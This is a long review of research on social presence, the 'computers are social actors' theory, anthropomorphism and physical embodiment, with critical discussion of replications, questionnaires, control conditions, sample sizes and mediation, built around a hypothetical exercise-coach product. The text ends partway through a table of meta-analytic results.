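# Social presence and anthropomorphic agents: how embodied characters affect motivation, cooperation and safety

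## What social presence is and why people respond to machines as company

Social presence is a person's sense of being with another social being during an interaction. That other being can be a friend on the telephone, a stranger in a chat window or a machine. Psychologists began using the term in the 1970s to compare telephones and video links with meetings in person, and later researchers applied it to devices and programs that behave somewhat like people. These include social robots, which do their main work by interacting with people, and virtual agents, which are computer-controlled characters without a physical body, as well as voice assistants and chatbots, which often have no visible form. Any such machine is an anthropomorphic agent if its looks, voice, words or behaviour prompt people to attribute human traits to it.

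Designers build these agents hoping that a sense of company will change what people do. A patient might finish a set of exercises because a robot seems to be watching, but the same feeling could lead someone to follow a machine's bad advice. Experiments can test whether either happens, but they are hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers meant by social presence and why they expected people to respond to machines socially.

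### From the telephone line to another mind

The first definition of social presence, by John Short, Ederyn Williams and Bruce Christie in 1976, covered only people talking to each other through a medium. They defined it as how salient the two people and their relationship are to each other during the conversation. Its two parts were intimacy, the feeling of connection, and immediacy, the psychological distance between the speakers. Both depend on cues such as facial expression, tone of voice and gesture, and some media carry more of these cues than others. Short and his co-authors therefore called social presence a "quality of the medium itself", as Oh, Bailenson and Welch (2018) recount in *A Systematic Review of Social Presence*. On this view, a telephone has more social presence than a letter, whoever uses them.

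The communication researcher Joseph Walther objected that people adapt. Given enough time, he argued, two correspondents can become as close by text as face to face, and sometimes closer, because writers can choose which sides of themselves to reveal. If he is right, the medium alone does not determine how close people become.

By 2003 the definition of social presence had shifted from the equipment to the user's experience. Biocca, Harms and Burgoon (2003) reviewed the competing theories in *Toward a More Robust Theory and Measure of Social Presence*, and their short definition, the "sense of being with another", is now the usual starting point. A conference abstract by Biocca and Harms, printed in ISPR's *Presence at ICA 2004* (2004), defines it more fully as the degree to which a user feels that another human being or intelligence is accessible and co-present through the medium. This definition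 can apply to machines because it includes the words "or intelligence" and requires only that the user feel another mind is accessible, whether or not that mind exists.

People confuse social presence with two related terms, especially in work on virtual reality. Telepresence is the feeling of being in the displayed place, and self-presence is the feeling that a virtual body is one's own. A person walking alone through an empty virtual house can have both without feeling any social presence.

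The studies that Oh and her co-authors collected give some support to both the old definition and the new one. Most of their comparisons between plain text and a channel with voice, video or an animated figure found more social presence in the richer channel. But all five studies that set a desktop screen directly against a virtual-reality headset found no difference. So the medium matters, mostly at the poor end of the range, and beyond that point better hardware does not reliably buy more company. (The review counts findings and does not pool them, and a null result from a small study is weak evidence.)

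### One coach, four bodies

Suppose a company develops a software exercise coach that counts squats, corrects posture and offers encouragement. The company delivers the same words in four ways: as text on a phone, as a voice from a speaker, as a figure on a screen, and as a small robot on the living-room floor.

Embodiment means having a body. The screen figure and the robot are embodied characters, while the text and the voice are not. Only the robot is in the room with the user, which researchers call physical co-presence. Both embodiment and co-presence are properties of the product that anyone can observe.

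Social presence lies in how the user experiences a machine, so it need not depend on the hardware. A robot that faces the wall and recites numbers may feel like an appliance, while a text message that asks about the knee the user complained of on Tuesday may feel like someone paying attention.

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. The user who thinks the coach is disappointed in her is anthropomorphising it. She could do the same to a car that will not start, even though she barely interacts with it. She might also wait politely for the coach to finish its sentence while sincerely insisting that it has no feelings. Researchers still disagree about how to classify this polite behaviour.

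Trust here means her willingness to act on the coach's advice, for instance to add ten kilograms to the bar. She may trust a bare heart-rate display completely without feeling that anyone is there. Liking is also different from presence, since an irritating coach can feel very present.

Social presence tends to occur alongside trust, enjoyment and attraction. Oh and colleagues cite a study of an online shop in which visitors who felt more social presence also reported more trust and enjoyment, and another in which social presence predicted attraction to a robot. Such correlations are informative only if the researchers measured social presence separately from the other responses, and they don't show which came first. If a company reports high "engagement" with its robot coach, that doesn't show that users felt accompanied, let alone that they should take the robot's advice.

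### The "computers are social actors" account

*It doesn't matter what you are!* (von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues, 2010) lists several older explanations for why people would treat a machine like the coach as company, knowing what it is. They may be young, ignorant or unwell, they may be reacting to a new technology and will stop once they are used to it, or they may really be addressing the programmer behind the machine. Many studies refuted the first explanation by finding that healthy adults also responded socially. The second was hard to test in 2010 because most research systems were too fragile to leave in an ordinary household for three weeks.

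In 1994, Clifford Nass, Jonathan Steuer and Ellen Tauber proposed that people automatically apply to computers the social rules they use with other people, without believing that the computer is a person. This account is usually called CASA, for "computers are social actors". Reeves and Nass, in *The Media Equation*, gave an evolutionary explanation. For nearly all of human history only living creatures behaved socially, so the brain never needed a quick way to tell real social behaviour from an imitation. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, called the process mindless, by which they meant that a cue such as language, interactivity or a familiar role like teacher triggers a learned script, and the person follows it without examining whether it fits.

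Their method was to take an established finding about how two people treat each other, replace one of the people with a computer, and test whether the finding still held. It often did. Participants rated a computer with a female voice as more competent on love and relationships, and one with a male voice as more competent on technology. They thought better of a computer that complimented them, even when they knew the compliments were random. They also gave more intimate answers to a computer that had first displayed information about itself.

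Nass's group also tried to rule out the programmer explanation. In *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, Sundar and Nass (2000) gave all participants the same interaction, but told some that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with the programmers. If people always have a programmer in mind, the label should make no difference. The group concluded from this line of work that people respond to the machine itself.

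In *Computers Are Social Actors*, the abstract of a Stanford seminar, Nass (1992) used the word "anthropomorphism" for people's social responses to computers. By 2000, Nass and Moon were using the word to mean a conscious belief that computers have human qualities, and they argued that it could not explain these responses because participants consistently denied holding such a belief. Those denials are weaker evidence than they seem, because people also deny beliefs that would sound foolish if they admitted them.

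### The politeness experiment

People rate a lesson more kindly when the teacher asks them about it than when a stranger does. The best-known study in the series tested whether people are polite to computers in the same way. Nass and his co-authors reported it in 1994, and *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) describes it at length.

In a tutoring session on a text-only computer, students read 20 facts about American culture, including that 43 per cent of American teenagers kiss on the first date. After each fact, they rated how much they already knew about it on a scale from 1 to 3. Students read in the instructions that the computer would choose facts from a pool of 1,000 to suit their knowledge, but they all saw the same 20 in the same order. The story was meant to make the session feel like an exchange.

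The students then took a 12-question multiple-choice test. The computer marked eight answers as correct for every student, regardless of what they had chosen. With each mark, it displayed a line of text praising its own performance as a tutor, which made it obvious that the polite opinion of it was a favorable one.

The researchers kept the machine as impersonal as they could. It had no face or voice. Its text used "this computer" instead of "I" and never addressed the student by name or mentioned emotions.

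Finally, each student rated the sessions on 21 items, using adjectives such as "helpful", "friendly" and "competent". Ten students did this on the computer that had taught them, ten on an identical computer in another room, and ten on paper. The average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the different one. Ratings on the same computer also varied less from student to student. The researchers took this as a sign of white lies, reasoning that honest opinions vary more.

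This effect is very large, though the result comes from only twenty people. The published test statistic implies an effect size, d, of about 1.5, meaning that the two group averages differ by about 1.5 standard deviations. Psychologists call a d of 0.5 a medium effect.

### The failed replication, and who can conclude what

Nobody repeated the experiment directly for almost thirty years. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, ran it again with 132 participants at Radboud University in the Netherlands, following the original scripts on a modern desktop but leaving out the paper questionnaire. The average rating was 5.7 on both the same computer and the different one (effect size −0.03), and the spread of the ratings did not differ either.

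With groups of 74 and 58, a result like that rules out effects larger than roughly 0.4 in either direction. People could still be slightly polite toward desktop computers, but not to the degree reported in 1994, at least among these students.

This seriously weakens the strong form of the theory. Reeves and Nass claimed that the response was automatic and held for every group they tested, regardless of age or knowledge. If so, thirty years of familiarity should not have changed the response.

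Heyselaar's explanation is novelty. Even daily computer users in the early 1990s mostly typed documents and e-mails, so a machine that taught them and commented on their answers was new to them. She points out that later studies tended to find the effect with technology that was new at the time, such as a talking navigation system in 2005, a lost robot asking for help in 2016 or the voice assistant Alexa in 2020, and not to find it with a text chatbot in 2003 or robots in 2021. But she classified these studies after their results were known. The pattern also seems strained, because it requires robots to have been novel in 2016 and ordinary in 2021, and chatbots to have already lost their novelty by 2003.

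She also raises a more mundane explanation. People now assume that computers share data, so students in the next room may have supposed that their tutor would see the ratings anyway, and been polite in both places. The averages fit this explanation. Both 2022 groups were close to the original same-computer score of 5.6, and far above the 4.5 that students gave when they thought their tutor would not see their ratings, though comparing raw scores across three decades and two countries proves very little. A paper questionnaire would have helped to settle the question, but she dropped that condition.

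Defenders of the theory can also reply that a modern desktop may have too few human characteristics to stand out, since Nass and Moon expected people to behave more socially toward computers with more of them. Von der Pütten and colleagues describe a later experiment that found the politeness effect with Max, an animated virtual agent. People rated Max more favourably when Max asked for the rating than when they gave it on a paper form. But this reply concedes much of the original claim, which was that a bare text screen is enough to produce social behaviour.

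*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) starts from the expectation that CASA still applies to chatbots, because they are an emerging technology and send richer social cues than desktop computers did. In *One size fits all?* (2026), however, participants did not extend to robots the small considerate choices they make for other people, even after the researchers adapted the task to suit robots. The paper questions whether robots still count as emerging. If the effect depends on novelty, the case for applying CASA to chatbots gets weaker with every year of daily use, but it may get stronger if the effect depends on social cues. Either way, the company with the exercise coach cannot assume that users will be polite to its plain text version.

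### Who sees a person in the machine

CASA explains the responses to machines that people have in common, but it explains much less about why one customer chats with the coach and another treats it as a timer. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) sets out the standard theory of these differences. It traces anthropomorphism to three causes, one based on knowledge and two on motivation.

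People know more about being human than about anything else, so they use that knowledge to make sense of things whose workings are obscure. Human-like features bring it to mind faster, and a pair of eyes or a voice on an object can be enough, as Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* explains. Someone who knows how the coach's software works has another explanation and will probably rely less on the human one.

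The second cause is people's wish to predict and control their surroundings, which psychologists call effectance motivation. Waytz's *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* takes the term from Robert White's 1959 work. If a robot coach stops halfway through a set for no visible reason, the user may explain the pause by thinking, "it is waiting for me to straighten my back." People have less reason to guess at the intentions of a predictable robot.

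The third is the wish for company. People who lack human contact may find some of it in things.

The theory predicts that people will anthropomorphise a machine most if they live alone, don't know how it works, and must depend on it even though it behaves erratically, and if the machine has a face. An engineer who built the machine and spends time with colleagues should be among the least likely to do so.

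Evidence that lonely people anthropomorphise more is mixed. A 2008 study by Epley, Akalis and others found that lonelier people attributed more human traits to objects. *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* reports the same link among 178 people, with objects such as an alarm clock that rolls away from the sleeper, and adds that thinking about a close, supportive relationship made people anthropomorphise less. Xiao, Elsherif and colleagues (2024), in *Insufficient evidence of a positive association between chronic loneliness and anthropomorphism*, repeated the 2008 work as a Registered Report, a format in which the journal judges the plan before anyone knows the results. They did not find adequate support for the link. Their result deserves extra weight because the format keeps disappointing results from going unpublished. It does not show that loneliness is irrelevant,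 and it does not challenge the separate finding about reminders of a relationship. But a designer who expects lonely users to bond with the coach is relying on the least well-supported part of the theory.

How far anthropomorphism overlaps with CASA is also unresolved. Reeves and Nass thought anthropomorphism took effort and so would fade when a person is tired or distracted, whereas the social reaction to a computer should persist. Epley describes part of anthropomorphism as automatic too, and reports that thinking about anthropomorphized objects engages the same brain areas as thinking about other people's minds. If he is right, the disagreement is partly about what "anthropomorphism" means.

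### Does it matter that people know?

Users of the exercise coach will know that it is software. On the mindless account, that knowledge hardly matters. Cues trigger scripts, and a program can supply the cues as well as a person can. A user should therefore respond to a given figure in the same way whether she thinks a trainer or an algorithm is behind it. Her response should change with the number of human-like cues the figure gives.

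The psychologist Jim Blascovich and his colleagues disagreed. Their threshold model of social influence, first published in 2002, came out of work on virtual reality, where a figure may be either an avatar, which the user believes to represent a live human, or an agent, which the user believes to be a program. Blascovich and Beall (2010), in *Digital Immersive Virtual Environments and Instructional Computing*, restate the model so that the user's belief that a human is behind the figure and the realism of the figure's communication can compensate for each other. Together they produce the user's conviction of being in a real exchange with someone, and once that conviction passes a threshold, the figure can influence the user. A figure the user knows to be a program therefore needs nearly perfect realism to have influence, whereas an avatar needs very little.

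A figure's social realism depends mostly on movement, such as walking, nodding and shifts of gaze, and has little to do with fine graphics. Human body parts matter because some movements need them, as waving needs an arm. Photographic detail serves only to show whom the figure represents. A crude figure that nods at the right moment should therefore create a stronger sense of social presence than a beautiful one that stares.

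The threshold does not apply to automatic reactions. Users flinch when a virtual figure throws a sudden punch, whether or not it is a program, and people keep a normal social distance even from figures they know to be programs. The realism required also depends on how much the situation matters to the user. A fairly crude program may have some influence in small talk about the weather, but it needs to be more realistic when something important to the user is at stake.

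The two accounts therefore agree about flinching and differ about deliberate responses, such as taking advice or being persuaded. For the screen version of the coach, they come apart like this:

| What the user believes, and what the figure does | Mindless response | Threshold model |
|---|---|---|
| Human trainer; figure nods and follows her with its eyes | Strong influence | Strong influence |
| Human trainer; figure barely moves | Weaker, because there are fewer cues | Still strong, because the belief is enough |
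| Program; figure nods and follows her with its eyes | As strong as with a human trainer | Strong only if the behaviour is almost perfectly lifelike |
| Program; figure barely moves | The same as a barely moving human trainer | Little or none |

To tell the accounts apart, an experiment has to vary the belief and the behaviour separately and measure a response more deliberate than a startle. Even then, defenders of either account can explain away unfavourable results. Blascovich and Beall did not quantify the threshold, so a defender can always say that an influential program was realistic enough and an ineffective one was not. Nass and Moon did not specify how many cues are enough either.

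If the mindless account is right, the company can tell customers plainly that the coach is a program without reducing the coach's influence. If the threshold model is right, telling them reduces that influence, most of all when the advice matters most to the customer, and only very lifelike behaviour can restore it.

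## Deciding what to measure and what to compare

A company that asks whether its exercise coach "works" can get almost any answer, depending on what it measures and what it compares the coach with. It is safest to decide first what behaviour the company wants, and then how to record it directly. Next, the company chooses questionnaires, which can help explain the result, and then the control condition, which is what the comparison group receives instead of the character. It chooses the number of participants last, because that depends on how large a difference the comparison is likely to show.

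For the coach, the behaviour might be finishing three sessions a week in the second month. (For a character that gives safety advice, it might be the user refusing an instruction that the researchers have deliberately made wrong.) A motion sensor could count the sessions in every group. The coach should not collect the results, because users might give it polite answers, and the comparison group may have no coach to ask them. The company should write down its main measure before it sees any data. Otherwise it can pick whichever of ten measures happened to improve.

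### Two questionnaires and their weak points

Researchers often measure social presence with the Networked Minds inventory, on which people rate statements about their partner from one to seven. Harms and Biocca (2004), in *Internal Consistency and Reliability of the Networked Minds Measure of Social Presence*, started with 100 statements and kept 36, six for each of these subscales:

| Subscale | Sample statement |
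|---|---|
| Co-presence | "I noticed (my partner)." |
| Attention | "I remained focused on (my partner) throughout our interaction." |
| Understanding the message | "It was easy to understand (my partner)." |
| Understanding feelings | "I could tell how (my partner) felt." |
| Emotional influence | "I was sometimes influenced by (my partner's) moods." |
| Behavioural influence | "I reciprocated (my partner's) actions." |

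Harms and Biocca tested their inventory on 240 students, who each spent five minutes getting to know someone face to face, by text or by video. Face-to-face conversation scored higher than the other two on four of the six subscales. But the inventory did not distinguish video from text overall, and text scored higher than video on two subscales, including understanding the message (4.46 against 4.08). Harms and Biocca accepted that either their inventory was not sensitive enough or the theory was wrong about video.

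Half the statements are also awkward when the partner is a machine, because they describe the partner's side of the interaction, as in "(My partner) noticed me." A user who believes that software notices nothing may disagree with that statement even if she has a strong sense of being accompanied. The 2004 test could not reveal this problem because all the students had human partners.

Different measures of presence do not always agree. In a pilot study of a robot and its virtual twin, *Are Robots Social Beings?* (Konrad, Gamage and colleagues, 2025) found that they agreed in some respects but not in others. It is therefore better to report each subscale separately than to average them, and to measure behaviour as well where possible. For example, *Auditorily Embodied Conversational Agents* (2026) describes recording how much people turned their heads and how directly they faced an agent they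 could only hear.

The Godspeed scales measure a person's impression of a robot. For each item, the person picks one of five points between two opposite words. The five scales cover anthropomorphism ("machinelike/humanlike"), animacy ("stagnant/lively"), likeability ("unkind/kind"), perceived intelligence ("foolish/sensible") and perceived safety ("anxious/relaxed").

The Godspeed scales are popular and free, but poorly tested. HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024) gives them 23 per cent on a checklist of good practice. Their developers reported no factor analysis, which checks whether the items in a scale belong together, and no test of whether the scales measure what they are meant to measure. The pair "artificial/lifelike" appears under both anthropomorphism and animacy, so those two scores will tend to rise together regardless of what the robot does.

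Weiss and Bartneck (2015), in *Meta Analysis Of The Usage Of The Godspeed Questionnaire Series*, looked for patterns in 18 studies of NAO, a small humanoid robot. (Bartneck helped develop the scales.) The results conflicted. One study found that gaze and gestures did not affect the ratings, while another concluded that a robot would be rated better if it reacted to a person's gaze. The samples ranged from 10 to 60 people. In 11 of the studies, participants rated the intelligence of a robot that was running a fixed program or controlled by a hidden human operator.

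Godspeed ratings are still useful for checking that users see a version meant to look more human as more human, but they don't measure whether anyone exercised more.

### When presence rises and behaviour does not

*Avatar Exposure and Strategic Coordination in Virtual Reality* (Chessa, Chessa and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 94 pairs of people, shows how far a presence score and behaviour can diverge. Half the pairs met as avatars in virtual reality and sorted a pile of shells and fish together without speaking. In the other pairs, each person sorted a pile alone. Everyone then had five minutes to clear 56 pieces of rubbish from a virtual room, without seeing their partner. Throwing an item in the black bin paid 20 cents, and recycling it correctly paid 10. But if partners together recycled at least 84 items, each received €10. Anyone who cleared the whole room earned another €3.

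Meeting the partner's avatar raised co-presence from 1.92 to 3.32 on a five-point scale, a very large effect (d = 1.48). The meeting had no significant effect on how many items people recycled correctly or on whether pairs reached 84. The researchers had registered both predictions in advance.

Pairs who had met did earn more, €33.01 against €28.91 (d = 0.35). Chessa and her co-authors attribute this to better coordination, arguing that these pairs wasted less effort recycling more than they needed to. That is hard to accept, because the extra items these pairs put in bins were worth only about 50 cents per pair, so most of the four-euro gap must have come from the bonuses. Perhaps more of these pairs reached the threshold and the experiment was too small to confirm it. The avatars also represented other people, and avatars controlled by a program might have had less effect.

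A chatbot can increase social presence while reducing motivation. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues (2026) had 543 people set a personal goal with one of five chatbots in December 2024. The simplest displayed two fixed messages and collected the answers. The most elaborate, which ran on GPT-4o, led people through the steps, suggested examples and gave feedback. People wrote much more specific goals with it than with the simplest one, and social presence was higher (4.34 versus 3.76 out of 7). But their stated intention to act on the plan was lower (5.22 versus 5.87). The researchers suggest that spelling out a goal may have made people notice how much work it would take. They did not follow up with participants, so the study can't show which group did more to reach their goals.

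A virtual human can also impair learning. *Effects of Social Contextual Variation Using Partner Avatars on Memory Acquisition* (2025) describes work by Petersen and others in which learners recalled facts less well with a virtual human than with sound alone, possibly because the figure distracted them. Realistic behaviour made the virtual human feel more present but barely affected what learners remembered.

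### What did the other group get?

The choice of control condition can matter more than the choice of character. The clearest evidence comes from teaching. In *Social robots*, de Winter, Dodou and colleagues (2026) collected 78 controlled studies with 4,819 participants. In each, a physical robot helped to train a mental skill such as vocabulary or mathematics, and learners took a test afterwards. They excluded studies in which the robot asked the test questions or gave hints.

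Nearly every group learned something, including the groups without a robot. In a wider set of studies, the average improvement from before training to after it was d = 1.08. A company that reports only how much its users improved is therefore mostly reporting that practice works. The robot's own contribution was much smaller, and it depended on the comparison:

| Comparison | Question it answers | Average effect (d) | People needed per group |
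|---|---|---|---|
| Robot or no training | Is a lesson with a robot better than no lesson? | 0.75 | about 28 |
| Robot or an unrelated activity | Is it better than being busy with something else? | 0.38 | about 109 |
| Robot or a virtual interface | Does a physical robot add anything to a screen? | 0.20 | about 392 |
| Teacher with a robot, or a human teacher | Does a robot help as an assistant? | 0.88 | about 20 |
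| Robot alone, or a human teacher | Can a robot replace the teacher? | −0.06 | about 4,360 |

The comparison with no training gives the most flattering figure that a manufacturer could honestly quote for a robot working alone, and it says almost nothing about whether the robot was necessary. A buyer choosing between a robot and a tablet needs the 0.20. (Syntheses that compare robots with screens directly bear on the choice of body.)

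The average of 0.31 for comparisons with human teachers is misleading because it combines 18 comparisons in which the robot assisted a teacher, averaging 0.88, with 27 in which it worked alone, averaging −0.06. The 0.31 is therefore not evidence that replacing teachers with robots would produce a gain.

The 0.88 comes from classes that had a teacher plus a robot and whatever exercises came with it, so a tablet with the same exercises might have helped just as much. A fairer test would give the comparison class that tablet. The researchers in each study also chose the robot's role, so studies with assistant robots may differ from the others in ways unrelated to the role.

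Meta-analyses usually give large studies more weight because their results are more precise, but De Winter and his co-authors counted every study equally. In the largest, 995 people interacted briefly with a robot and answered three health questions, and the reviewers saw no reason for it to outweigh a smaller study with longer lessons. That is reasonable up to a point, but it also gives a small study with a lucky result as much weight as a large, careful one, and small studies are more likely to be published when their results are striking. The true averages are probably lower than the published ones. The reviewers also included studies without random assignment, which makes the averages less reliable.

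The average effect was 0.17 in European studies and 0.53 in studies from elsewhere, and differences in control conditions did not explain the gap. The reviewers checked for biased reporting by having Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro score how positively each paper described its robot. Papers with more positive wording reported larger effects (a correlation of r = 0.47). Honest reporting would produce some of this correlation, because better results justify more positive wording. Some individual cases are more worrying. In a 2015 Japanese study, the robot group did far worse than the group with a human teacher (d = −0.85), yet the researchers described the two as equally effective. The European papers were also less positive in tone, which is consistent with a difference in reporting habits but does not prove one.

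### How many people to recruit

The last column of the table comes from a standard approximation for comparing the averages of two equal groups:

n per group = 15.7 / d²

The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent in a two-sided test, which allows for a difference in either direction. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80 per cent power, so it will detect a real effect of size d four times out of five. For d = 0.75, the formula gives 15.7 / 0.5625, or about 28 people per group, and for d = 0.20 it gives 15.7 / 0.04, or about 392. Because d is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

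Few studies in this field are large enough to reliably detect the effects they look for. The 78 teaching studies averaged about 62 people each, or 31 per group if each had two equal groups. An experiment of that size has only about a one-in-eight chance of detecting an effect of 0.20. To be significant, the measured difference must be at least 0.5, which is at least two and a half times the true effect. Anyone who reads only the significant results will therefore overestimate how much robots help.

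*A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) reports that an experiment like its own with 25 participants would clearly support the hypothesis only 41 per cent of the time, a figure the researchers calculated afterwards. *A Systematic Review on Reproducibility in Child-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes a series of three studies on whether people trust a robot more when they are involved in its actions. The effect was significant at first but disappeared when the researchers repeated the work with more people.

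Published averages are therefore a risky basis for planning. The company would do better to base its sample size on the smallest improvement that would justify the coach's cost. If that is one extra session a month, and the standard deviation across users is about four sessions, then d is 0.25 and each group needs about 251 people. If a fifth are likely to drop out, the company should recruit about 314 per group.

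### When more than the character changes

If two groups differ in several ways at once, even a large sample cannot show which difference caused the result. The 2026 paper *Artificial Intelligence as a Training Tool in Clinical Psychology* compares practice with a text chatbot to practice with an avatar, and predicts that the avatar will help by conveying tone, emotion and facial expression. This comparison is a fair way to choose between two finished products, but it cannot show whether the face mattered, because a voice without a face might have had the same effect.

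The same problem affects the most impressive robot results in the teaching review. In four studies a robot beat a virtual interface by more than 0.75, but in three of them the robot also offered more interactive or practical feedback, such as a question-and-answer module or a wider range of apps. To learn what a body adds to the exercise coach, the company would have to keep the words, voice and feedback the same and change only the body.

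A different kind of confusion arises in "Wizard of Oz" studies, where a hidden person controls some or all of what the robot does while participants usually believe that it acts by itself. This is an inexpensive way to test a design before building it, but the results apply to a robot with a human helper. The operator may understand a mumbling child when speech recognition would not, or may slow the robot down. De Winter and his colleagues included such studies, and the operator slowed the robot down in one of the Dutch ones.

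Participants may also suspect that a person is controlling the robot, and according to the threshold model, that belief alone would give the robot more influence. Researchers can at least ask participants what they believe. *Perceived Agency During Agent-Avatar Control Transitions in Virtual Reality* (2026) uses a seven-point scale from "Computer Program" to "Real Human", with separate questions about speech and non-verbal behaviour.

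Experiments that last a single session cannot separate the character from its newness, so a claim about lasting habits needs repeated sessions.

### The trouble with "because it felt present"

Researchers often want to show that a character worked because it created social presence. To test this, they multiply how much the character raised presence by how much the outcome rises with presence among people who had the same character. If the product is reliably above zero, they report that presence mediated the character's effect.

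Schimpf and colleagues found this for goal commitment. The elaborate chatbot raised presence by 0.58 points, and each extra point of presence was associated with about 0.11 points more commitment, so the indirect effect through presence was about 0.06 points. Yet average commitment was 0.26 points lower with that chatbot than with the simplest one, although in their own test the overall negative effect on commitment was not significant. They nonetheless recommend using social presence to strengthen commitment.

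That advice depends on the second number, but the study did not randomly assign how much presence people felt. People in a good mood may rate both the chatbot and their own commitment highly. Commitment may also produce presence, if people who are already committed enjoy the conversation more. Everyone answered both sets of questions straight after the session, so the data cannot rule out either explanation. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, lists both problems among its reasons to expect mediation tests to be invalid in general.

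Maxwell and Cole (2007) add that mediation is by definition a process of change over time, so measuring everything once cannot track it. The company could measure users' sense of the coach's presence in the first week and their exercise in the fourth, adjusting for how much they exercised beforehand. This would make reverse causation less likely, but a cheerful user could still score high on both. A stronger test would also change presence directly, for example by having the coach remember a user's sore knee in only one of two groups, though memory may also help people exercise for reasons other than presence.

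### Changing only the avatar

*An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (Hamada and Gu, 2026) describes Deskmate, a tool from November 2026 that makes it much easier to isolate the effect of an on-screen body. Deskmate adds an avatar to a commercial voice AI without altering the service. The participant talks to the AI as usual in a browser tab. Deskmate measures simple properties of the tab's audio, such as loudness, and uses them to move the avatar's mouth and change its expression. It does not use the microphone or transcribe the conversation. The same code worked with the voice modes of ChatGPT and Grok.

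Researchers can show one group no avatar, another a motionless avatar and a third an avatar whose mouth moves with the voice. Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of adding an avatar, and comparing the last two shows the effect of its mouth movement. A server randomly assigns participants to groups of about equal size. The avatar disappears while participants fill in questionnaires, so all groups see the same screen. The server also records how long people use the system, so researchers can compare the ratings with a measure of behaviour.

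The conversations will still differ. Someone who sees a face may talk about more personal things, and the AI will then reply differently. In *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025), what people talked about was linked to the kind of avatar they had, and those who talked about the AI system itself felt the least rapport with it. Deskmate therefore measures the avatar's total effect, including any change it causes in the conversation, because that is the effect a company needs to know when deciding whether to add a face to its coach.

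Hamada and Gu warn against removing the influence of the conversation statistically, for instance by comparing only people who found it equally interesting. If the avatar makes dull conversations more interesting, the people who rate theirs as interesting with an avatar will differ from those who do so without one, and the comparison loses the benefit of random assignment. To measure the direct effect of the face, researchers should play the same recorded speech to everyone.

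Deskmate's expressions follow the sound of the speech rather than its meaning, so the avatar could look happy while the AI delivers bad news. The provider may also update the voice AI during an experiment, so researchers need to record the dates and the version. Hamada and Gu have not yet run a study with participants.

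## Choosing a body: robot, screen character, voice or text

The exercise company can deliver its coach as text, a voice, a figure on a screen or a small robot. A robot that carries boxes needs arms to do its job, but the coach only counts, corrects and encourages. A screen figure can do all of that for less money, so the robot is worth its price only if people respond to it differently.

The embodiment hypothesis holds that a physical body has a measurable effect on how people see a social agent and how well they perform with it. Kidd (2003) tested this in *Sociable Robots*. He compared a robot with an animated character and a human, then a robot in the room with a robot on a television. He used two different tasks in case the answer depended on the task.

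### The robot that asked people to throw away books

An often-cited 2011 experiment by Bainbridge and others supports choosing a robot. A humanoid robot gave participants simple tasks, ranging from moving stacks of books between shelves to dropping a stack in a bin (Deng, Mutlu and Matarić, 2019, *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots*). Some participants were in the room with the robot, while others saw the same robot over live video. Different parts of the session tested greetings, cooperation, trust and personal space.

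People readily greeted the robot and moved books for it whether or not it was physically there. When it was, they were more likely to carry out an unusual request to throw the books away. They also kept a greater distance from it and rated the interaction more positively in questionnaires.

People still complied more with the robot in the room, and gave it more personal space, when the researchers tried another version of the video with three-dimensional information added to make the gestures clear. They added it because a flat picture makes it hard to see where an arm is pointing, so people watching the video might not have known which books the robot meant.

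This is a clean test of physical co-presence, because the robot was the same and only its location changed. It is less useful for deciding what to buy, because the company's alternative to a robot is a character drawn for the screen, which may well work better than a video feed of a robot. The robot's physical presence also made no obvious difference to ordinary cooperation. It mattered for a request that people had good reason to refuse, and people have no such reason to refuse most of what an exercise coach asks.

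Getting people to continue a tedious task is closer to a coach's job. In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021) borrowed the setup of a coach in the room or on live video. Sixty participants practised finding hostile vehicles in blurry radar images until they felt ready for a test. The first four times a participant asked to move on, the coach urged more practice.

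After first asking to stop, people carried on for an average of 936 seconds with a coach in the room and 700 seconds with a coach on video. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.054), but met it after the researchers adjusted for how long each person had practised beforehand (p = 0.047). The number of images people inspected in that time did not differ reliably. A third of the participants had a human coach, so the difference can't be attributed to robots alone. People continued for 1,292 seconds with the human coach and about 580 with either of the two robots, a much larger difference than the one between coaches in the room and on video.

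*The Physical Presence of a Robot Tutor Increases Cognitive Learning Gains* went further in separating the parts of a character. Its 100 participants solved puzzles with no advice, with random advice from a robot, or with personalised advice from a voice alone, a robot on video or a robot in the room. As the title says, the robot's physical presence increased learning. If the groups were equal, each had 20 people, and comparing two groups of that size can reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.9 or larger. The average advantage of robots over virtual interfaces in the previous section's teaching studies was 0.20. The experiment is therefore good evidence that presence can help with puzzles, but not of how much it helps.

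### Counting wins and averaging effects

*The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015) surveyed 33 experiments and recorded the direction of each effect. Robots in the room were more persuasive than robots on video or equivalent virtual characters, and people saw them more positively. People also performed better with a robot in the room than with one on video.

Deng and colleagues reviewed a larger set of 65 experiments published between 2003 and 2017. They classed 41 (63.1 per cent) as wholly positive for the physical robot, ten as mixed but mostly positive, ten as neutral, one as mixed but mostly negative and three as wholly negative. Of the 57 experiments that measured how people perceived the agent, 43 favoured the robot, as did a majority in every category of task.

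The size of this advantage is less clear. Esterwood, Guan and colleagues (2025) estimated it for three outcomes in *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?*. They used only studies that directly compared a robot in the room with a similar robot on a screen or in virtual reality, and they averaged the effects as correlations, where zero means no difference. The last column of the table converts their intervals to d, assuming groups of equal size.

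| Outcome | Studies | People | Average r | 95% interval for r | The same interval as d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | 11 | 642 | −0.01 | −0.18 to 0.15 | −0.37 to 0.30 |
| Social presence | 9 | 376 | −0.12 | −0.41 to 0.16 | −0.90 to 0.32 |
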